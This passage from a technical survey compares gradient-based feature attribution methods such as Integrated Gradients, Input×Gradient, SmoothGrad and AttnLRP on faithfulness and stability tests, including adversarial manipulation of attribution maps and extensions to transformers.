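| TimeX++ | 99.1% | 0.027 |
| IG, absolute values | 97.4% | 0.342 |
| IG, signed values | 85.5% | 0.248 |

The same IG scores rank first on both tests, but with their signs kept on one and removed on the other. Jang and colleagues' variant of IG, which keeps segments of the series intact on the path from the baseline, reached a CPD of 0.366, compared with only 0.142 for DeepLIFT. The network was a GRU, a gated recurrent network, and DeepLIFT had also diverged from IG on Ancona and colleagues' LSTM.

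CPD is also biased, because a ranking that alternates between positive and negative features makes the output swing back and forth, and every swing adds to the total. For this reason, Jang and colleagues warn users not to reorder features by sign.

The values used to replace removed inputs also affected IG's lead. In a related MIMIC-III test with zeros as replacements, IG scored 0.549 and GradSHAP, which averages over several baselines, scored 0.522. With average values, GradSHAP was slightly ahead, at 0.250 against 0.243. IG matched or beat GradSHAP with both replacements on the other five real-world datasets.

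*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compared several path-based variants of IG. The variants that ignored the gradient's sign at each point on the path had the best fidelity and stability, and restoring that sign made the results worse. The sign of the final attribution was still meaningful.

### Why the verdicts differ

EvalAttAI and CPD ask about different changes to the input.

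| | EvalAttAI | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the input | Small shift of every feature | Replacement of one feature at a time |
| Fill value | None | Zero or the average |
| Part of the attribution used | All values, with their scale | Order of the absolute values |
| Quantity recorded | Accuracy | Changes in class probabilities |
| Pure gradients included | Yes | No |

The data and networks also differ, but those differences can't fully explain the disagreement, because Nielsen and colleagues found the same reversal when they ran deletion and EvalAttAI on the same networks. The proofs about Infidelity predict such a reversal, since the attribution with the lowest error depends on the perturbation.

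Jang and colleagues did not test a pure gradient, so their results show that IG can outperform specialised methods but cannot show whether the input factor caused its success. *From What to How* (2025) reports a similar result for internal components of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Activation times gradient and IG outperformed the baseline methods in a test that set the components' activations to zero.

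### What removal tests can establish about the input factor

When a test replaces feature i with a fill value cᵢ, the input factor (xᵢ − cᵢ) gives the direction and size of the change. Replacing a pixel that has a positive gradient lowers the score if the pixel is brighter than the fill and raises it if the pixel is darker. If the pixel already equals the fill, replacing it has no effect, however large its gradient. Taking the absolute value of the gradient removes the misleading sign but still ignores how far the pixel is from the fill.

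A removal test can show whether the input factor helps predict the effect of replacing features with a particular value, but not that it helps predict the effect of small changes.

Input×Gradient and the plain gradient use the same slope, so comparing them isolates the effect of multiplying by the input. Comparing IG with the plain gradient doesn't, because IG also uses an average slope. In Nielsen and colleagues' deletion test, Input×Gradient ranked above the plain gradient on the ordinary and noise-trained networks but below it on the Bayesian one. IG ranked above both on all three networks, so the average slope probably contributed to its success.

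IG and Input×Gradient give the same attributions in Hesse and colleagues' bias-free AlexNet, which removes this ambiguity. Multiplying the gradient by the input greatly improved the result on one of their metrics and slightly worsened it on another, so its benefit depended on the test even when the gradient was the same.

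## Measured stability under small and adversarial input changes

Stability tests change an input so little that a person would hardly notice, then compare the attributions before and after. Some tests add random noise to measure how much an attribution typically moves. Others search for the change that alters the attribution most, which approximates the worst case. Most searches require the model to keep its predicted label, because a new label could justify a new explanation. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) say such tests are useful in practice because users often assume that the explanation of one input also applies to similar inputs, and may act on it wrongly.

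### Random and searched changes

The two designs can give very different results. In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) estimated the worst case from 500,000 random inputs near each image and again from 500,000 chosen by a genetic algorithm. The algorithm favours candidates whose attributions differ most from the original, recombines them and randomly alters the resulting inputs. The table gives averages over 100 images. CelebA contains photographs of faces.

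| Dataset | Max-Sensitivity, random | Max-Sensitivity, searched | Lipschitz ratio, random | Lipschitz ratio, searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 15.2 | 36.1 | 2.8 | 13.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.5 | 328.1 | 40.2 | 314.9 |
| CelebA | 11.3 | 192.2 | 3.6 | 65.6 |

The search found Max-Sensitivity values 2 to 17 times as large as random sampling did. Yeh and colleagues estimated their values from 50 random inputs, so those values are probably far below the true maxima. *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions* (2024) lists Average-Sensitivity as an alternative. This measure suits random noise better because it doesn't depend on finding the maximum.

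A single unit shows why a search is so much stronger. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, analyse a score q(w·x), where q is a smooth nonlinear function. Its gradient is q′(w·x)·w. A small input change δ alters every component of this gradient by approximately the same fraction:

(w·δ) · q″(w·x) / q′(w·x)

Suppose w has length 1 and every feature moves up or down by ε. If the signs are random, w·δ has a standard deviation of ε. If each sign matches the sign of the weight, w·δ is ε·Σ|wᵢ|, which can be as large as ε√d for d features. This maximum is about 55ε for a 32 × 32-pixel colour image and 388ε for a 224 × 224-pixel one. Ghorbani and colleagues found that attributions were easier to disturb on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which fits this analysis.

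### Local Lipschitz estimates

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used both designs on a convolutional network trained on MNIST. When they added random noise to a digit, the predicted probability barely changed, but the attributions varied considerably, especially those from LIME and occlusion.

They then searched for the largest local Lipschitz ratio around each of 100 digits, letting each pixel change by up to 0.1. The search used Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier results to choose each new input. They allowed 200 evaluations per digit for the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, IG, epsilon-LRP and occlusion, but only 40 for LIME and SHAP, which take longer to compute.

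The search found input changes that altered every method's explanations, but the gradient-based methods were more stable than the model-agnostic ones. LIME was especially unstable, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute to its scoring a few large patches of the image. Its smaller search budget can't explain this, since a search with fewer evaluations tends to underestimate the maximum instability.

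The Lipschitz ratio is less useful for comparing pure gradients with input-contribution methods because it depends on the scale of the input, although Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola treat it as a number without units. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, gradients become 255 times smaller and distances 255 times larger. The ratio for the pure gradient falls by a factor of 65,025, while the ratio for Input×Gradient falls by a factor of only 255, because contributions don't change with the scale. The pixel scale can therefore determine which of the two appears more stable.

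### Attacks that keep the label

Ghorbani and colleagues searched for changes that alter the attribution while the network keeps its label. They attacked the plain gradient, DeepLIFT and IG on 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had labelled correctly. They took absolute values and scaled each map to sum to 1. Each attack then repeats the step

x ← x + α·sign(∂D/∂x)

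and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. D measures how far the attribution has moved, and three choices of D give three attacks:

- The top-k attack lowers the share of attribution on the k pixels that originally ranked highest.
- The mass-centre attack moves the map's centre of mass as far as possible.
- The targeted attack raises the share of attribution in a region that the attacker chooses.

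After 300 steps, the attack returns the image with the largest D among those that kept the label. The derivative of D depends on second derivatives, which are zero inside the activation regions of a ReLU network. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore computed the steps with softplus instead of ReLU, then tested the altered images on the original network.

When random noise moved every pixel up or down by 8 levels, on average less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-ranked pixels stayed in the top 1,000, for all three methods. The top-k and mass-centre attacks reduced this overlap and the rank correlation much further, without much effect on the network's confidence. IG was the hardest method to attack on both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, but it was still vulnerable. One targeted attack on a photograph of a trailer truck shifted the focus of all three methods to a cloud above the truck.

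The overlap figure exaggerates the visible effect of noise. The top 1,000 pixels are only 2 per cent of a 224 × 224 image, and if a high score moves to the neighbouring pixel, the overlap falls although the map looks the same. Ghorbani and colleagues observed that random noise left the overall shape of the maps largely intact. Movement of the maps' centre of mass agreed best with visible changes.

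IG's advantage could come from the factor x − x′, which barely changes under a small attack, or from averaging the gradient along the path. DeepLIFT also multiplies by x − x′, yet it was easier to attack. Huang and colleagues found that DeepLIFT and IG were the most stable methods on MNIST, while Input×Gradient and guided backpropagation were among the least stable. They didn't test the plain gradient. But since Input×Gradient also multiplies by the input, averaging is the more likely source of IG's stability.

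### Copying another image's map

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, set a harder task for the attacker. They started with a photograph x and an arbitrary target map t, and looked for a nearby image y that minimises

‖φ(y) − t‖² + γ·‖F(y) − F(x)‖²

The first term moves the attribution towards the target. The second keeps all the class probabilities F, not just the label, close to their original values, and γ sets the balance. As in Ghorbani and colleagues' attack, the search used softplus in place of ReLU, but the final test used ReLU.

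Dombrowski and colleagues attacked 100 ImageNet photographs on VGG-16 for each of six methods, using another photograph's attribution map as the target. The methods were the plain gradient, Input×Gradient, IG with a zero baseline, LRP, guided backpropagation and pattern attribution, which backpropagates with weights adjusted by learned patterns. In one example, a photograph of a dog received the attribution map of a cat. They also produced a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated".

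The attack came close to the target for every method. The changes to the photographs were hardly visible, every label stayed the same, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. Tests of the plain gradient on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave comparable results. The experiment doesn't give a reliable ranking of the methods, because Dombrowski and colleagues tuned the attack separately for each one.

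Completeness does not protect against such an attack because it fixes only the total of the attributions. An attacker can keep the score the same and still redistribute that total among the pixels.

The LRP result is for the z⁺ rule, which ignores negative contributions, with a related rule for the first layer. The attack on Input×Gradient also applies to LRP's epsilon rule, because the two methods are identical on a ReLU network when ε is negligible.

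### Curvature and the softplus remedy

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the attack through the level surface, the set of all inputs with the same score as x. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface. An attacker who keeps the score constant moves along the surface, so the gradient can turn quickly only if the surface bends sharply. On a circle of radius R, for instance, the curvature is 1/R, and moving a distance s along the circle turns the perpendicular by an angle of s/R.

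Let n(x) be the gradient scaled to length 1, and D(x, y) the length of the shortest path from x to y along the surface. For a network with softplus activations, they prove that

‖n(y) − n(x)‖ ≤ |λ|·D(x, y) ≤ β·C·D(x, y)

Here λ is the largest curvature of the surface near x, and C depends on the network's weights. The softplus function, log(1 + e^(βz))/β, is a ReLU with a rounded corner. As β grows, the corner sharpens, softplus approaches the ReLU, and the upper bound on the right goes to infinity. The distance D can also be much larger than the straight-line distance between the images, so two nearly identical images can have very different gradients even where the curvature is moderate.

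The theorem requires the gradient to have a minimum length, because a small input change can greatly change the direction of a very short gradient. The constant C contains products of weight sizes in successive layers, so it can be huge for a deep network. The theorem is more useful for showing that a lower β tightens the limit than for the limit's value.

For example, the score f = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − 1) is 1 at both (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.01). The table shows the effect of replacing both ReLUs with softplus, using a zero baseline for IG.

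| Activation | Gradient, first point | Gradient, second point | Change in gradient | Change in Input×Gradient | Change in IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.014 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (1.00, 0.27) | (1.00, 0.73) | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.014 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (1.00, 0.48) | (1.00, 0.52) | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.014 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.73, 0.50) | (0.73, 0.50) | 0.005 | 0.018 | 0.012 |

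IG is stable even without smoothing because the second ReLU is active for only a very short part of the path. Replacing the ReLUs with softplus stabilises the gradient and Input×Gradient. At β = 1, Input×Gradient changes more than the gradient does, because smoothing doesn't remove the direct effect of multiplying by the new input values. A drawback of smoothing is that the gradient gives x₂ a score of 0.50 at the first point in the table, although a tiny change in x₂ there has no effect on the ReLU network.

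Dombrowski and colleagues proposed keeping the ReLU network for predictions and using softplus only to compute the attribution. They found that a β of around 1 worked well. When they lowered β on manipulated images, the original maps reappeared for all the methods they considered. They also tested an attacker who knows about the smoothing and attacks the smoothed map directly. All six methods were more robust with softplus, and the image changes were about as visible as before or slightly more so. The theorem covers only the gradient, so the evidence for Input×Gradient, IG and LRP is experimental.

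SmoothGrad protected the gradient and LRP about as well as softplus did, but it needs 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent for a single ReLU unit. The softplus slope equals the ReLU slope averaged over random noise added to the unit's summed input, with a standard deviation of about 1.8/β. In deeper networks, the two methods gave visually similar maps.

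### How scaling changes the ranking

As in the earlier example of f = x₁x₂, scaling the maps hides any change that multiplies every score by the same factor. In Ghorbani and colleagues' single-unit example, the raw gradient can change a great deal, but its scaled version doesn't change. The instability they measured on real networks must therefore come from several units with different weights.

Consider f = (x₁ + x₂)² at (0.1, 0.1), when x₁ rises by 0.01.

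| Method | Before | After | Raw change | Change when each map sums to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.42, 0.42) | 0.028 | 0 |
| IG, zero baseline | (0.02, 0.02) | (0.0231, 0.021) | 0.003 | 0.034 |

IG is about nine times as stable as the gradient on the raw values, but the gradient is perfectly stable after scaling. The raw comparison suits users who read the scores as amounts, and the scaled one suits those who look at a heatmap.

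Real networks can show the opposite effect. In Yeh and colleagues' MNIST tests, with maps scaled to length 1, Input×Gradient was more stable than the plain gradient, probably because most MNIST pixels are black and have a value of zero, so multiplying by the input suppresses unstable gradients in the background. After smoothing, the plain gradient was more stable. Smoothing removes most of the instability in the gradients, so the direct effect of the input matters relatively more.

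The main experiments on input-contribution methods therefore use different notions of stability.

| Experiment | Input changes | Treatment of the maps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola | Searched | Change in scores divided by distance | Gradient-based methods more stable than LIME |
| Ghorbani and colleagues | Random and searched, same label | Absolute values, ranks and top pixels | IG more stable than the gradient and DeepLIFT |
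| Yeh and colleagues | Random | Length 1 | IG more stable than Input×Gradient |
| Huang and colleagues | Random and searched, same label | Correlation between maps | DeepLIFT and IG more stable than Input×Gradient |

Like scaling, correlation removes the effect of multiplying every pixel by the same factor, but it also removes the effect of adding a constant to every pixel. Chen, Guo and colleagues argue in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* that numerical distances between maps don't match human perception, and propose measuring whether the top-ranked features stay the same. That is closer to how people use a short list of important features, though on photographs it has the problem with neighbouring pixels described above.

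### Does stability cost faithfulness?

An unstable attribution can be faithful. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the plain gradient remains correct under their attacks, because it gives the network's local sensitivity both before and after. The two maps differ because the network responds differently at the two inputs. A method that hides this difference may be easier to use, but it doesn't describe what the network does at each input.

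Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that making explanations more stable often makes them less faithful. They prove that composing a model with a kernel, which averages the model over a neighbourhood, makes its explanations strictly more stable. This may also make the explanations less faithful, and they prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. Their experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures support the argument.

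Yeh and colleagues are more optimistic. They conclude that the right amount of smoothing can improve both faithfulness and robustness, as it did in most of their tests. They also prove that if an attribution is much more sensitive than the model, its Infidelity must be high somewhere nearby. If the model responds almost identically to the same perturbation of two neighbouring inputs, but their attributions predict very different responses, at least one of the predictions must be wrong.

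The two positions are compatible, because smoothing can make a map better at predicting the effect of larger input changes but worse at predicting the effect of tiny ones. The table shows an example with f(x) = ReLU(x − 10) at x = 10.01, just above the corner. It compares the plain gradient, SmoothGrad with σ = 1 and a map that is always zero. Infidelity is measured here with random perturbations that have a standard deviation of 1.

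| Attribution | Score | Max-Sensitivity, radius 0.1 | Infidelity | Error for a step of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 | 1 | 0.49 | None |
| SmoothGrad | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 50% of the step |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 100% of the step |

SmoothGrad is far more stable than the gradient and has about half the gradient's Infidelity, because the larger perturbations cross the corner. For a step that stays on one side of the corner, the gradient is exact and SmoothGrad is wrong by half. The constant map is perfectly stable and explains nothing, yet its Infidelity is almost as good as the gradient's. Reports of stability therefore need to include a measure of faithfulness and the size of the change it tests.

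Too much smoothing reduces faithfulness even for larger input changes. At x = 12, noise with σ = 1 gives a SmoothGrad score of 0.98, close to the true slope of 1. With σ = 100, the score is 0.51, because about half of the noisy copies fall in the flat region, which perturbations of size 1 rarely reach. This fits Yeh and colleagues' finding that Infidelity rose again at high noise on MNIST.

In 2025, Mehrpanah and colleagues took the stricter view that smoothing away the network's fine detail reduces faithfulness. They attribute the grainy look of gradient maps to the ReLU network's reliance on such detail, so by their measure SmoothGrad's maps are cleaner but less faithful. Their plot of this trade-off also includes guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM, but not IG or LRP.

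*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) smooths attributions by approximating the median of the maps over noisy inputs, instead of the mean that SmoothGrad uses. On images, this slightly worsened the usual insertion and deletion results for some methods, but significantly improved results on versions of these tests designed to measure robust faithfulness. Median smoothing can therefore help when an explanation must also hold for nearby inputs, but hurt when it only has to hold for one exact input.

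Tadesse and colleagues treat the balance as a choice that depends on the task. They add that stability is hard to optimise in practice, because the stability of an attribution at one input depends on the attributions at other inputs. Optimising it for even one photograph means also choosing attributions for many nearby photographs.

### Training the model instead

Tan and Tian's phrase "for free" refers to robust models. They prove that a model's robustness determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model needs no extra smoothing. Huang and colleagues tested several ways of training such models. The table gives the lowest correlation their search found between an image's map and the map of a nearby image with the same label. They consider two maps inconsistent if the correlation is below 0.4.

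| Dataset | Ordinary training | Penalty on curvature | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| CelebA | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.55 |

Adversarial training helped most on all three datasets, but only the CelebA result passed the threshold. Protection against random changes was much stronger. On MNIST, the typical probability that a random neighbour has an inconsistent map fell from about 2 per cent to less than one in a trillion. The adversarially trained models were also less accurate.

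Huang and colleagues also searched for the reverse failure, in which the label changes but the map stays nearly the same. On the ordinary MNIST network, they found altered images with a new label whose maps had an average correlation of 0.93 with the original map. Adversarial training reduced this to 0.59. They suggest that DeepLIFT and IG are vulnerable here and stable elsewhere because averaging over the path from a reference point tends to preserve the map.

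An attribution map can correctly stay similar when the predicted label changes, since even a linear classifier can change its label while its gradient stays the same. But a user who relies on the map to notice a manipulated input would get no warning.

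## Transformers: why attention and normalisation change the comparison

The proofs that the input-contribution methods agree mostly concern ReLU networks, which are linear inside each activation region. Transformers don't have this property, because they multiply input-dependent quantities together and also divide by them. Both operations break the link between the sum of the Input×Gradient scores and the model's output.

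### Attention, softmax and layer normalisation

A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are pieces of text or square patches of an image, and represents each token as a vector called an embedding. An attention layer then updates each token with information from the others. It computes a "query" vector for the token it is updating and a "key" vector for every token, and takes the dot product of the query with each key as a matching score qᵢ. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output is a weighted sum of "value" vectors vᵢ, one per token:

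pᵢ = exp(qᵢ) / Σₖ exp(qₖ), and y = Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ

The weights and the values both depend on the input, so attention multiplies one function of the input by another. Most layers run several such computations, called heads, in parallel.

Layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean of a set of activations and divides by √(Var + ε), where Var is their variance and ε is a small constant such as 10⁻⁶. The RMSNorm variant skips the subtraction. Transformers also have fully connected blocks between the attention layers, and skip connections that add each block's input to its output.

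### Why the attributions stop summing to the output

Suppose that multiplying all the inputs by a changes the output from f(x) to aᵏ·f(x). Differentiating both sides with respect to a, at a = 1, gives

Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ = k · f(x)

For a ReLU network without biases, k is 1, so Input×Gradient sums to the output. For a product of two inputs, k is 2, so the sum is twice the output. Dividing a vector by its length gives k = 0, because scaling the vector no longer changes the result, so the sum is zero.

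The table gives one example of each operation. The first multiplies an attention weight p = 0.5 by a value v = 4. The second evaluates x₁/√(x₁² + x₂² + ε) at (x₁, x₂) = (3, 4), with ε = 10⁻⁶. IG uses a zero baseline.

| Attribution | Product, output 2 | Normalisation, output 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 2 and 2, total 4 | 0.38 and −0.38, total 0 |
| IG, exact integral | 1 and 1, total 2 | 3.75 and −3.15, total 0.6 |
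| IG, 20 points on the line | 1.05 and 1.05, total 2.10 | 1.38 and −1.38, total 0 |
| *Effect of removing each input alone* | *2 and 2* | *0.6 and −0.4* |

An attribution can fail completeness badly and still predict the effect of removing a single input fairly well. Input×Gradient counts the product twice because it credits each factor with the whole product. That divides the output incorrectly, but each credit matches the effect of removing that factor alone, since setting p or v to zero removes the whole product. In the second example, Input×Gradient is too low for x₁ and nearly right for x₂.

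IG satisfies completeness in theory, but normalisation makes the integral hard to compute. Along the line from zero to the input, the normalised value jumps almost at once from 0 to 0.6 and then stays there. Twenty evenly spaced points miss the jump, so the computed attributions sum to about zero. Even the exact scores, 3.75 and −3.15, are oddly large for an output of 0.6, and they grow further apart as ε shrinks. Real transformers also have skip connections and often biases, which reduce the effect, but a user who relies on IG's completeness still needs to check the computed total.

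Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what Input×Gradient does in the actual layers. Write R for a token's relevance, meaning its vector multiplied by the gradient and summed over the components. For an attention head, they found

total R of the inputs = total R of the outputs + 2 Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x)·∂f/∂yⱼ

Here Covⱼ is the covariance between the matching scores and the token vectors, under the attention weights for output j. (The paper assumes both have a mean of zero, but its derivation gives the same formula without that assumption.) The scores depend on the tokens, so the covariance is rarely zero.

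Suppose an attention head has a fixed query of 1 and two scalar tokens, 1.10 and 0, that serve as both keys and values. The attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the output is 0.82. Input×Gradient gives 1.05 to the first token, 0 to the second and 0.23 to the query, a total of 1.28. This total exceeds the output by less than in the plain product because the softmax limits how far the weights can move.

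For LayerNorm, the result is

total R of the inputs = [ε / (ε + Var)] × total R of the outputs

With ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, about one millionth of the total relevance remains. The individual scores are still nonzero, but the positive and negative ones cancel, as in the second example of the table.

### Holding the weights and norms constant

Ali and colleagues repair both layers by treating the troublesome factor as a constant. The procedure has four steps:

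1. Run the model normally and record every attention weight and every normalising factor.
2. Treat the attention weights as fixed numbers, so that each head becomes a linear layer acting on its input tokens.
3. Treat √(Var + ε) as fixed, so that LayerNorm becomes linear too.
4. Compute Input×Gradient on the resulting model.

In code, this is done by detaching the recorded factors, so that the software doesn't compute gradients through them. Detaching makes the backward pass slightly faster. Ali and colleagues measured 0.012 seconds per explanation, against 0.017 for ordinary Input×Gradient. Input×Gradient computed this way is a form of LRP, because Input×Gradient and the epsilon rule coincide on linear layers.

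In the two examples, the value now gets 2 and the attention weight 0, while x₁ gets 0.6 and x₂ gets 0. The totals are correct, but treating the norm as constant hides the fact that removing x₂ would raise the output from 0.6 to 1. The repair also gives the query no relevance, so it can show which tokens a head attended to but not why it attended to them.

To check conservation on trained models, Ali and colleagues compared the summed attributions with the output score. The repaired totals followed the output closely, with small gaps that they attribute to biases. The Input×Gradient totals did not, and on a graph transformer that classified MNIST digits from image segments, they were almost anticorrelated with the output.

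They then tested faithfulness on nine datasets by starting with a sequence of "unknown" tokens (or an empty graph), adding the real tokens in order of relevance, and recording the probability of the correct class. The table gives the area under the resulting probability curve for five of the datasets, where higher is better. SST-2 and IMDB are film reviews, T-Hate contains tweets labelled for hate speech, and BACE contains molecules. Gradient-weighted attention combines attention weights with their gradients across the layers.

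| Method | IMDB | SST-2 | T-Hate | BACE | MNIST graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.673 | 0.664 | 0.640 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.872 | 0.821 | 0.762 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.772 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention weights constant | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.797 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| Norms constant | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.829 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both constant | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.838 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

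Using both repairs gave the best result on all nine datasets, and also in a second test that removed the least relevant tokens first. Most of the gain came from the LayerNorm repair. Holding only the attention weights constant did slightly worse than ordinary Input×Gradient on IMDB and BACE.

In the MNIST row, Input×Gradient violates conservation but is almost as faithful as the repaired version. Its totals were nearly the opposite of what they should have been, yet its ranking of the segments scored 0.942, against 0.948 after the repairs. A wrong total affects a ranking test only when the error differs between features. Ali and colleagues didn't test a pure gradient or IG, so these results compare versions of the input-contribution approach with each other and with attention-based scores.

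### AttnLRP

The repair leaves some computation unexplained. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* notes that early versions of LRP for transformers used special rules only in the attention blocks, not the fully connected ones. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) sets out rules for every operation, including those on the path through the queries and keys.

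Linear layers use the epsilon rule. Activation functions with one input and one output use the identity rule, which passes all the relevance through unchanged. Normalisation layers also use the identity rule, which has the same effect as holding the norm constant. Achtibat and colleagues derive the rule for normalisation by linearising the layer around zero instead of the actual input.

For a product of N factors, each factor receives 1/N of the relevance. This is also the Shapley value with a zero baseline: the product is zero until the last factor arrives, and each factor is equally likely to arrive last. In an attention head, the rule first divides the relevance Rⱼ of an output component among the terms pᵢvᵢ in its sum, and then splits each term in half:

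share of the weight pᵢ = share of the value vᵢ = ½ · (pᵢvᵢ / yⱼ) · Rⱼ

Without the factor of ½, applying the epsilon rule to both sides of the product would double the relevance, for the same reason that Input×Gradient does. With it, p and v each get a relevance of 1 in the example where p = 0.5 and v = 4, as they do with IG.

The half that goes to the attention weights continues through the softmax to the matching scores. If Rᵢ is the relevance of weight pᵢ, the score qᵢ receives

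qᵢ · (Rᵢ − pᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ)

Input×Gradient would also give this result at the softmax, so Achtibat and colleagues change the treatment of products and norms but keep the slope for the softmax. For scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the first score receives 2 × (1 − 0.88) = 0.24 and the second receives 0. The remaining 0.76 goes to a bias term, which is necessary because the softmax returns positive weights even when every score is zero.

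Earlier LRP rules required the softmax to pass on all its relevance. Some of it went to scores close to zero, and the next layer then divided by those scores. For one question about Mount Everest put to the language model LLaMa 2-7b, two of these rules produced relevances as large as 10¹⁵ in magnitude, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

The softmax rule has weaknesses of its own. When one token takes nearly all the attention, the slope is close to zero and the bias term absorbs nearly all the relevance that reaches the softmax, which can be half of the head's total. Achtibat and colleagues count this relevance as conserved, but it never reaches a token. The rule's results also depend on where the zero point of the scores is set. Adding 1 to both scores leaves the attention weights unchanged, but changes the relevance the scores receive from 0.24 and 0 to 0.36 and −0.12, with the same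 total. Shifting the pixel values similarly changed the maps in Kindermans and colleagues' experiment.

### AttnLRP against Input×Gradient and IG

Achtibat and colleagues tested LLaMa 2-7b on IMDB film reviews and on next-word prediction in Wikipedia articles, with about 4,000 samples each. They replaced token embeddings with zeros, once from the most relevant token to the least and once in the reverse order. The faithfulness score is the area between the two resulting logit curves, so higher is better and a random ranking scores about 0.

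They also tested Mixtral 8x7b and Flan-T5-XL on SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short texts. Mixtral 8x7b sends each token through a few of several "expert" blocks, while Flan-T5-XL processes the input with one stack of layers and generates the answer with another. Here the score is the share of correctly answered questions for which the token with the highest attribution lies inside the annotated answer.

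| Method | LLaMa 2, IMDB | LLaMa 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, SQuAD | Flan-T5, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.01 | −0.07 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.25 | −2.22 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| LRP, weights and norms constant | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
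| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

AttnLRP had the highest score in every column, though it tied with gradient-weighted attention on Flan-T5. It was also ahead on a vision transformer, where it needed the gamma rule with a tuned γ. AttnLRP takes one backward pass per explanation, while the version of IG in this test takes 20.

On Wikipedia, Input×Gradient was indistinguishable from a random ranking. Ali and colleagues had found it well above random on IMDB, with a much smaller model and a different replacement for removed tokens. The tests differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of the different results, but the good results on small transformers don't carry over to every larger one.

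IG beat Input×Gradient on both LLaMa tasks and on Mixtral, but scored only 0.10 on Flan-T5, where Input×Gradient scored 0.60. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the weakness of gradient-based methods to noisy gradients in deep models. Summing over only 20 points may also have hurt IG, because a normalised value changes quickly near zero. Achtibat and colleagues ran all the methods in a 16-bit number format, which adds rounding errors.

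SmoothGrad is the only pure gradient method in the table, and the removal test puts it at a disadvantage. Setting a token's embedding to zero changes each component by a different amount. Summing the token's signed gradients instead gives the effect of raising every component equally, which is a poor guide to the effect of removing the token. SmoothGrad's −2.22 on Wikipedia is therefore weak evidence about whether it measures local sensitivity correctly. The SQuAD scores are also limited because, as Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge, a model may correctly use words outside the annotated answer.

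An ablation tested which rules matter by starting with the version that holds weights and norms constant and replacing its rules one layer type at a time. On LLaMa, new attention rules raised the Wikipedia score from 7.85 to 9.49, and the full set of new rules raised it to 10.93. LLaMa's fully connected blocks also contain a product, a gate like those in an LSTM. The gain was largest on Mixtral, where the softmax that chooses the experts adds another product. Accuracy there rose from 0.50 to 0.70 with the attention rules and to 0.96 with all of them. On Flan-T5, which has neither the gate nor the expert softmax, accuracy rose by only about 3 or 4 points.

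### Does the sign match the effect of removal?

Most removal tests use an attribution's ranking and ignore whether its signs are right. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, check the sign directly. They take the token x* with the largest absolute attribution w(x*), remove it, and record the fall in the probability of the predicted class:

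ΔC = f(x) − f(x without x*)

A violation occurs when w(x*)·ΔC is negative, for example when a token with a large positive score counts against the prediction. Liu and colleagues removed tokens by deleting them, blocking attention to them and replacing them with a mask, then averaged the results across the three methods.

The study compared older attention models, built on recurrent or convolutional networks, with VisualBERT and LXMERT, two transformers that answer questions about images. Lower rates are better.

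| Method | Older attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention weights | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Attention × gradient, one layer | 6.9% | 28.7% |
| Input×Gradient | 12.1% | 50.1% |
| Integrated Gradients | 9.5% | 41.9% |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | – | 21.2% |

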